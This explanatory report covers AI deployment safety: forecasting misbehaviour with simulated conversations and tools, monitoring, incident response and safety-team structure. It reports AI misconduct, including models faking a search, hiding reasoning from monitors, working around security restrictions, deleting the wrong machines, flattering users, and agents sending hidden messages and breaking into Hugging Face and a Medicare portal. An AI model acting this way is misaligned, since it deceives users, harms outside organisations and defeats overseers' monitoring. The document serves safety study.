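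The simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They had been more accurate in eight of nine before Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake that had made the prompts look worse. The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

They also worked out where the errors came from. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate of a misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it answers messages from its own, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate in ChatGPT. Then

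$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from failing to copy the real product exactly. The largest errors came mainly from the second factor. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its copy of the product but can't obtain next month's conversations in advance. The researchers suspect the copy was inexact mainly because it used different software to generate replies, a difference they have since fixed.

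### The calculator-hacking case

Williams and colleagues know of only one new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. In calculator hacking, as it is called, GPT-5.1 did a calculation in the browser and passed it off as a search. A user who asked for 18 per cent of 2,450 might well get the right number and have little reason to complain, but might trust the answer more because of a search that never happened. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, which means earning credit in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage.

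The team ran its retrospective audit on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 launch, in which the model answered old conversations. The audit would have caught the behaviour before release. The old conversations did not need to contain any examples of the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its new answers. A fixed set of test prompts might never have triggered it.

One success in hindsight is weak evidence that the method finds novel failures. The researchers call it "limited positive evidence" about the audit's sensitivity.

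The GPT-5.4 forecast is a reason for more caution. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied that the problem was nearly gone when it had tripled. Underestimates like this would also make new failures harder to find. If calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4, an audit of 200,000 simulated replies would have contained three or four cases, compared with about 70 if the simulation had matched the real rate.

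OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a stricter test of a monitor that checks the company's own coding traffic. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI took labelled cases, removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. Of the cases that had previously received a 3, 95 per cent still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3 again.

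The monitor therefore detected a problem in nearly every case, but reviewers would not have read most of them. OpenAI was developing another stage to show reviewers unusual cases with low ratings.

### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise a simulation. They gathered real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new last reply, and six groups of standard tests, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and tests for deception. Other copies of GPT-5.2 then examined the results in three ways.

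| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, asked directly, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The chain of thought mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| The chain of thought considers how someone will grade or oversee the work | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

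Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out what ChatGPT could do or asking for help with school assignments.

The last row measures what OpenAI calls *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden checks will run on its code after submission. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test, and it also matters in real use, since a model that behaves well only because it expects a monitor to catch it may misbehave when it expects no monitor. People who checked a sample of ChatGPT traffic by hand confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of replies. It had become more common while OpenAI was training o3 for ability, before any safety training.

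These figures are strong evidence that simulated conversations avoid the obvious clues in standard tests, but weaker evidence that a model could never tell a simulation from real use. The judge saw one conversation at a time and may have labeled as real anything that looked like ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 also continued its own conversations in the experiment, whereas in an actual forecast a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A sufficiently capable model might notice the change of style.

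### Simulating tools for agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, each depending on files and services that have since changed. The developer also can't let an unreleased model act on the live systems, because it could leak or delete data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent sends a command, this *tool simulator* writes the result that the real tool would plausibly have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 the simulator, and they gave the simulator four aids:

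- the original trajectory, so that an identical command could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a closed environment where the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the shared beginning of a trajectory with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, however, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's mistakes. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge chose the simulated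 run 42 per cent of the time.

The original trajectory is especially valuable because it records when a service failed. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, which a simulator that always reports success would hide. If the streaming company's logs contain last week's billing timeouts, the simulator can return the same timeouts to the new assistant. Without them, the assistant would cancel every subscription correctly in the test, and the company would install it without finding the wrong pauses.

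The technique takes ongoing work. When Nubank simulated customer conversations, most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Engineers had to keep updating the simulated tools, their examples and their login procedures to match the real ones.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has used deployment simulation for several models since, though it has not yet shown repeatedly that the forecasts are accurate. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the main case in which the company checked blind forecasts against what happened in ChatGPT. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

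For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, OpenAI compared simulated replies from GPT-5.5 and the new model to the same sample of conversations, so that any error affecting both equally would cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and that misrepresented work completion would fall by about 30 per cent. The company accepted a 10 per cent chance of a false result in each category and did not correct for the number of categories, so some of the smaller predicted changes may be due to chance. The audit found no new class of misbehaviour and no calculator hacking.

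The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. This mistake resembles the support assistant's wrong pause, but the agent later admitted what it might have destroyed. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is good evidence for the method. However, the two were not fully independent, because some replayed trajectories came from internal use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

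### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Williams and colleagues had three OpenAI models write new last replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The estimated rates of misbehaviour differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

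Across five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 per cent of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so an outsider can use the estimates to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect that a rate has doubled. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use.

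Outsiders would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The study's replies passed through the same safety systems as ChatGPT's, which an outsider cannot copy exactly. Outsiders also usually can't read the chain of thought. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

The biggest weakness is in work with tools. For the six misbehaviours most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other misbehaviours. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. These conversations include little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to agents.

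Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Eleven of the models that Sheahan and Carroll ranked also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which.

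### What the simulation cannot reach

The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the streaming company adds a feature for sharing a subscription between households, last week's conversations will contain no requests for it. Using the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes, such as a new season of a popular series, but not with abilities the old model lacked, which are also the ones that most need testing.

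Simulations are also unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest weighting the sample towards risky conversations, but for now they recommend other tests, including deliberate attacks on the model, for rare and catastrophic failures.

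Many of the graders depend on an honest and readable chain of thought. For instance, a grader can recognise a fabricated fact because the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which could lower the number of flags even if its behaviour were the same. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real, though the flags alone aren't enough to measure its size.

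Finally, the ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The team left out users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If the streaming company's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, none of its conversations would be in the sample. To test a new version before switching to it, the streaming company would have to replay its own logs and simulate its billing system.

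## Stopping a failure and checking the repair

When a monitor, a customer or an employee reports a problem, the developer has to confirm it, rate its severity, notify someone able to act, and limit or withdraw the system. The developer then has to search its past logs, repair the fault, build a test from the failure, and restore access in stages. OpenAI and Anthropic describe most of these steps, and several ways to get them wrong, in accounts of their own failures.

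### From the alarm to the first limits

To confirm an alarm, someone has to read the original records and try to reproduce the behaviour. The usual error is to accept the first harmless explanation. On Thursday, the streaming company's analyst assumed that the customers had changed their minds. Reading ten of the trajectories would have shown that they hadn't. Waiting for complete proof is also risky. Some faults are hard to repeat, so a failed attempt to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that there is none. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that changed depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

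The severity rating determines how quickly everyone else responds. It should reflect how bad a single case is, how many people the failure could reach, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Early on, people tend to rate only the harm they have confirmed, which is usually small because they have only just started investigating.

They may also underrate a minor incident of an entirely new kind. In September 2026 Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, confirmed a security flaw that an OpenAI agent had used to enter its statistics website. It rated the impact as "low", according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That was reasonable for the data involved, since Services Australia had no evidence that the agent had read patient records. But another four days passed before anyone told the prime minister's office about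 the incident, which Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described as possibly the first known hacking of a government website by an AI agent.

The person who confirms a failure often can't stop the product, so the warning has to reach someone who can. An early notice marked as unconfirmed is usually better than a firm one later, because the recipient can start to prepare. A common mistake is to send the warning to a general address instead of a named person. OpenAI reported the Medicare access to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency opened the message for almost 36 hours. A sender should ask for an acknowledgement and phone if none comes.

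Any OpenAI employee can now flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI announced this in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex ones. Complex cases include those that affect other organisations, so the cases outsiders most need to know about have no set deadline. A developer can still warn the affected organisation privately before publishing, and may be legally required to do so.

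The hardest decision is whether to limit the system before anyone has confirmed the failure. Suppose the alarm has a probability $q$ of being real. If it is real, each day of normal running causes harm worth $h$. A limit that prevents this harm costs $c$ a day, whether or not the alarm is real. While staff investigate, it makes sense to limit the system if

$$q h > c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{h}$$

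The length of the investigation cancels out, because both the harm and the cost of the limit grow with it. Suppose each wrong pause costs the streaming company \$20 in refunds and staff time. At 100 wrong pauses a day, $h$ is \$2,000. The company has at least three ways to respond (the costs are invented).

| Measure | Cost per day | Worth taking if the chance of a real failure is above |
|---|---|---|
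| Staff approve every pause | \$400 | 20% |
| Restore the old version | \$1,200 | 60% |
| Switch the assistant off | \$200,000 | Not worth it even if the failure is certain |

If the company had thought on Wednesday that the alert had a 30 per cent chance of being real, it should have sent the pauses to staff and left the new version running. People often consider only switching the product off, which is so expensive that they wait until they are nearly certain. When the harm is more severe, switching off makes sense at a lower probability. If each failure exposed a customer's home address and the company valued that harm at \$20,000, switching the assistant off would be worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance.

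The formula leaves out one harm false alarms can do. If monitors keep stopping a product when nothing is wrong, managers will start to override them, and may override a correct alarm too. This is another reason to begin with a small limit that staff can quickly remove.

### From the search of past logs to the return

After the harm has stopped, the developer has to decide how far back and how widely to search its logs. The search should extend beyond the version and product in which someone noticed the fault. The streaming company, for example, should also check older versions and account changes other than pauses. OpenAI found the Medicare access through a broad search like this, reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of past training and test runs. Staff should copy the relevant records before they repair anything, in case the repair deletes them.

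A repair can remove the cause of a failure or only block the symptom. The streaming company could block the symptom within a day by rejecting any pause command that follows a request to cancel. But the assistant might then downgrade the subscription and still report that it had cancelled it. Correcting that tendency in the model takes longer. The company may need the block in the meantime, but it should still correct the model.

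Next, the developer turns the failure into a test. Suppose the faulty assistant repeats the wrong pause in half of all replays when the company recreates both the request to cancel and the slow billing system. Five replays then give a 97 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The fault occurs in only one of 2,000 ordinary conversations, so the company would need about 6,000 of those for a 95 per cent chance. If the repaired assistant makes no mistake in 60 replays, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of these situations. A 50 per cent failure rate produced 100 wrong pauses a day, so the repaired assistant could still make up to ten a day. Ruling out more than one a day at the same confidence would take about 600 replays without a mistake.

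The main choice is how broad to make the test. If it covers only pauses after a timeout, developers may train the model to avoid that one mistake and conclude that they have fixed the general tendency. The streaming company should also include downgrades, changes of address and other slow systems, and withhold some of these cases from the people making the repair. The test also needs harmless cases, such as a customer who accepts a pause, so that the company can tell if the repaired assistant starts refusing them.

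Finally, the company restores access in stages and decides when to widen it. That decision should depend on how many times the failure could have occurred since the repair. The most common mistake is to count days without an alarm instead. A week without a billing system slowdown provides almost no evidence that the company has fixed the wrong pauses, however many customers use the assistant. The company should keep any extra monitoring in place until the difficult situation has come up often enough to test the repair.

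### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's account of its long-running model, published in July 2026, covers most of this procedure. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. The existing safety tests dated from when models worked on shorter tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a security restriction. The new model often kept trying, and in one case it worked for an hour until it found a way around the restriction.

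OpenAI's release tests had missed these failures. After finding them, the company paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on them, with tasks as long as those in real use. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them.

OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory while the model is working, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue, so the only harm is one interruption. But this leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished, and the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let most of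 the dangerous commands through. Users may look more closely at a pause that comes with an explanation of what the monitor found than at a routine request, though OpenAI gives no figures on how they respond.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before taking effect. Its severity rating might have been higher if it were based on what the model tried to do.

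OpenAI then returned the model to limited internal use. Several weeks later, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the system cautious and was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This is good evidence that a developer can find new failures in limited use, stop, and change its system before expanding access, but weaker evidence that the repair worked. The account comes from OpenAI and omits the dates of the first failure, the pause and the return, as well as the number of cases in the replay. If there were 20 serious cases and the safeguards caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. And because the company designed the safeguards after studying these incidents, they should work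 better on them than on a failure nobody has seen.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

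Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Faced with good test results and a few people's doubts, OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

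The favourable figures were not fully independent of the training, because thumbs-up ratings had helped train the update and were also one of the measures in the A/B test. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, both the training and the test will favour agreeable answers. The testers provided a different kind of evidence, and the company gave it too little weight.

Such doubts need not always block a release. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. If that happens often, stopping each time would hold up many harmless updates. A less disruptive response would be a short delay in which the testers describe what bothers them and someone writes a quick test for it.

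The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also describes widespread reports from users before the rollback.

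Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout, or longer counting from the A/B test. That was fast, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The quick change to the instructions was a sensible first step because it reduced the problem somewhat while the slower rollback went ahead.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is hard to measure and the A/B test looks good.

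### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's failures in August and September 2025 came from three overlapping faults in the servers that run Claude, so users saw different symptoms at different times.

| Fault | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
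| Engineers installed a faulty server setting | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software change triggered a hidden bug | 25 or 26 August | Errors in choosing the next word or part of a word | 4 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but staff did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. An affected user's later messages often went to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

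Anthropic's regular evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic had also released changes to small groups of users first, but relied too heavily on noisy evaluations to judge them.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protected users but kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. Anthropic does not estimate how much delay the limits caused, and the confusing mixture of symptoms would have caused delays anyway. It said it would develop tools for investigating reports without weakening users' privacy. The streaming company could ask each customer who complains for permission to show that conversation to an engineer, which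 would give engineers the evidence without opening other customers' records.

The third fault shows how a repair can expose an older problem. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and chooses among the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that servers using Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. In some configurations, this shortcut returned completely wrong results.

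Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It had first withdrawn the change from Claude Haiku 3.5, then from Opus 3 eight days later, when it noticed complaints that fitted the bug. It also withdrew the change from Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. This was a reasonable precaution because the bug was known to be inconsistent and a rollback had few drawbacks. By 12 September, Anthropic had reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and acted on each.

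### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about Claude Code in 2026 to three separate changes in the product, all resolved by 20 April. As in 2025, the changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, and users reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

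One of the changes, shipped on 26 March, was supposed to speed up sessions left idle for more than an hour by clearing Claude's older reasoning once. A bug caused the software to clear it again at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Willison (2026) singled out this fault in discussing Anthropic's report on his weblog. The detection delay for this change was at most 25 days.

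Fortune (2026) reported that some users were angry about how long Anthropic took to confirm the problems they had reported, and said they felt "gaslit". After the 2025 faults, the company had promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, yet complaints again led it to the problem. The 2026 faults were in the software around the model, so tests built from the earlier server faults may not have covered them. Tests built from past incidents protect well against a repeat of the same fault but may miss a new one elsewhere.

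### Two incidents during training and testing

The incidents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and at the Australian Medicare portal involved unreleased agents that OpenAI was training or testing. The agents had no customers, so OpenAI couldn't expect ordinary complaints. The people affected worked at outside organisations that had no reason to know the agents existed.

Most of the dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

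| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after a service fails, and later resumes testing |
| 9 July | Agents begin to attack systems outside OpenAI |
| 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's production systems |
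| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack and notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

According to the dates in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face noticed and ended the attack within about two days of the agents entering its production systems. OpenAI took longer to learn that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the public disclosure on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it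 had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI detected the attack 11 days after it started and 69 days after the first unauthorised message. The 69-day delay is more relevant to early detection, because one OpenAI team had seen signs of the problem in late May. The leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the messages or what they meant. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. What is known about the missed warning in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

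*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an outside critique, argues that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to its products would have caught the behaviour. This is plausible, since OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during training. But it searched with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the incident, so the result does not show what the earlier monitor would have found.

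The agent gained access to the Medicare portal on 18 June, or early on 19 June Australian time. OpenAI searched its past runs and had documented the incident by 12 August, so detection took at most 55 days. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency opened the email on 11 September, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. Its own systems had not detected the access.

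OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, but the flaw stayed open for those four weeks, and an early warning would have let the agency close it sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

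### Who noticed first and how late

Detection delay in the table runs until the developer recognised the failure. Where the developer has published only the date of a fix or an internal record, the figure is a maximum.

| Case | Stage | First observer | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | Released product | Expert testers had doubts before release; users then reported it | About 3 days from rollout |
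| Three Claude server faults, 2025 | Released product | Users | At most 30, 8 and 10 days |
| Claude Code fault of 26 March 2026 | Released product | Users | At most 25 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Limited internal use | OpenAI, during monitored use | Not published |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Training and testing | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face noticed the attack | 11 days from the attack, 69 from the first message |
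| Medicare portal, 2026 | Training and testing | OpenAI, in a search of past runs | At most 55 days |

In several of these cases, someone saw a sign of trouble well before the developer understood it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release, Claude's users complained for weeks, and an OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May. Another monitor might have helped, but so would better follow-up on the warnings people had already given. In the Medicare case, nobody appears to have noticed anything until OpenAI searched its records, so that case is a stronger argument for examining trajectories soon after they are produced.

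None of the developers reports that an automated monitor was the first to detect a failure in a released product. This is weak evidence that monitors rarely come first, because a developer has little reason to publish a long account of a fault that its monitor caught within an hour, but strong reason to explain one that thousands of users have complained about. The product failures also come from only three investigations, because Anthropic found its three server faults together. Even if those investigations were a random sample, monitors could still come first in up to 63 per cent of all investigations, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

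The delays are biased in both directions. Failures that a developer caught quickly are probably missing, which makes the typical delay look longer than it is. Failures that nobody has found yet are also missing, and they may have the longest delays of all. The shorter delays for products do not show that products are safer than internal tests, because outsiders can see flattery in a chatbot much more easily than an agent's activity on a private network.

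The cases show that good metrics can hide a failure that testers have sensed, that privacy rules can slow a diagnosis, and that an outside organisation can notice a developer's agents before the developer does. Estimating how often these things happen would require records of every confirmed failure, including those that a monitor caught early, with the dates of first occurrence, first warning, recognition and containment.

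OpenAI's new framework is a partial step towards such records. Its reports are meant to describe how the company discovered each problem, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. But the company chooses which cases to publish and warns that they do not indicate how common misbehaviour is. One incident in the first set dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and the public learned of it 11 months later.

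## Deciding where safety staff sit and what they may stop

The leaders who handled OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 did not know what another team had noticed in May. Safety staff read the monitors' alerts and investigate them. Where a company places these staff and who manages them partly determine whether a warning reaches its leaders.

### Three arrangements

A company can put safety staff in each product team or in one central safety team. It can also combine the two, so that safety staff work in the product teams but report to the head of the central team. The table shows how an alert about the streaming company's support assistant moves through each arrangement.

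| | Staff in each product team | One central team | Embedded staff who report to the central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert first | The assistant team's safety engineer | An analyst who reads alerts from all products | The embedded engineer, with a copy to the central team |
| Who interprets it | The same engineer, with colleagues who built the assistant | The analyst, who may have to ask the product team | The embedded engineer, who can ask either group |
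| Who can stop the product | Usually the product manager | The head of safety, if the company has granted that power | The embedded engineer for a short time, then the head of safety |
| Who sets that engineer's or analyst's pay and promotion | The product manager | The head of safety | The head of safety, after hearing from the product team |

These are typical forms, and a company can combine their elements differently. The power to stop a product is separate from the *reporting line*, the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. For example, the streaming company could let an embedded engineer withdraw the assistant even though the product manager decides her salary, but she might then hesitate to use that power against her manager's launch.

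### The case for and against embedding

The main advantage of embedded staff is that they know what has recently changed. The monitor flagged the wrong pauses on Wednesday morning, but recognising the fault took another two days, partly because the analyst who opened the alert didn't know how the billing system worked. If an embedded engineer had recognised the fault within an hour, and restoring the old version had still taken four hours, the fault would have reached about 221 customers instead of 417.

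An embedded engineer can also prevent some failures. If she attends the meeting where the team designs the cancellation feature, she can ask what the assistant will do when the billing system is slow. Changing the design at that point takes an afternoon, but changing it after launch means finding and refunding customers.

Repairs can also be faster when safety staff work closely with the people who build the model. A technical lead on the Gemini safety team said on Google's podcast that blocking the exact wording of a harmful request is very quick but fails when someone rephrases it, while even a small round of extra training takes weeks. The team has developed narrower training methods that take a few hours, plus a few more to install the result.

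The most serious argument against embedding is the pressure to ship, which can distort decisions about when to limit a product. For the streaming company, having staff approve every pause cost \$400 a day and was worthwhile if the alarm had more than a 20 per cent chance of being real. Suppose half of the \$2,000 a day that a real failure costs comes out of the customer-service department's budget. A product manager who looks only at his own budget sees a harm of \$1,000 a day, so his threshold rises to 40 per cent. If the alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, he won't limit the assistant, even though doing so would be better for the company.

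Practitioners recognise this pressure. Attendees at the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that some developers keep a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence domains. Another attendee said that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring unless they want it. On the same podcast as the technical lead, the product manager for Gemini safety said that the pressure to ship fast is "everywhere right now". These are opinions, and neither source measures how often such pressure changes a decision.

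Embedded staff can also become isolated. A lone safety engineer has no safety colleague to check her judgement, and she may come to share her team's view of which faults are normal. Teams then end up with different standards. The support assistant's team might investigate every wrong account change, while the search tool's team tolerates such changes because users can undo them.

### The case for and against a central team

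A central team can find patterns that individual product teams would probably miss. Suppose four of the streaming company's products share a fault, each produces an average of two flagged cases a week, and staff suspect a pattern only when they see five in one week. Each product team then has about a 5 per cent chance of noticing the pattern in any week, and there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the four does. A central team that receives all the cases has a 90 per cent chance. This assumes that its analysts recognise the cases as the same fault, which is harder if each product describes it differently.

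A central team also makes better use of scarce specialists, since a company with three of them and ten products can't embed one in each product team. Attendees told Rao and colleagues that it is difficult to hire qualified experts and to train existing staff for monitoring. One warned that too little expertise could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

A central safety team is separate from the product teams, so its analysts see only the records they are sent and may not know what is missing. Central approval can also be slow. One workshop attendee complained that months can pass before an organisation approves a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. If a safety check takes that long, product teams will look for ways around it.

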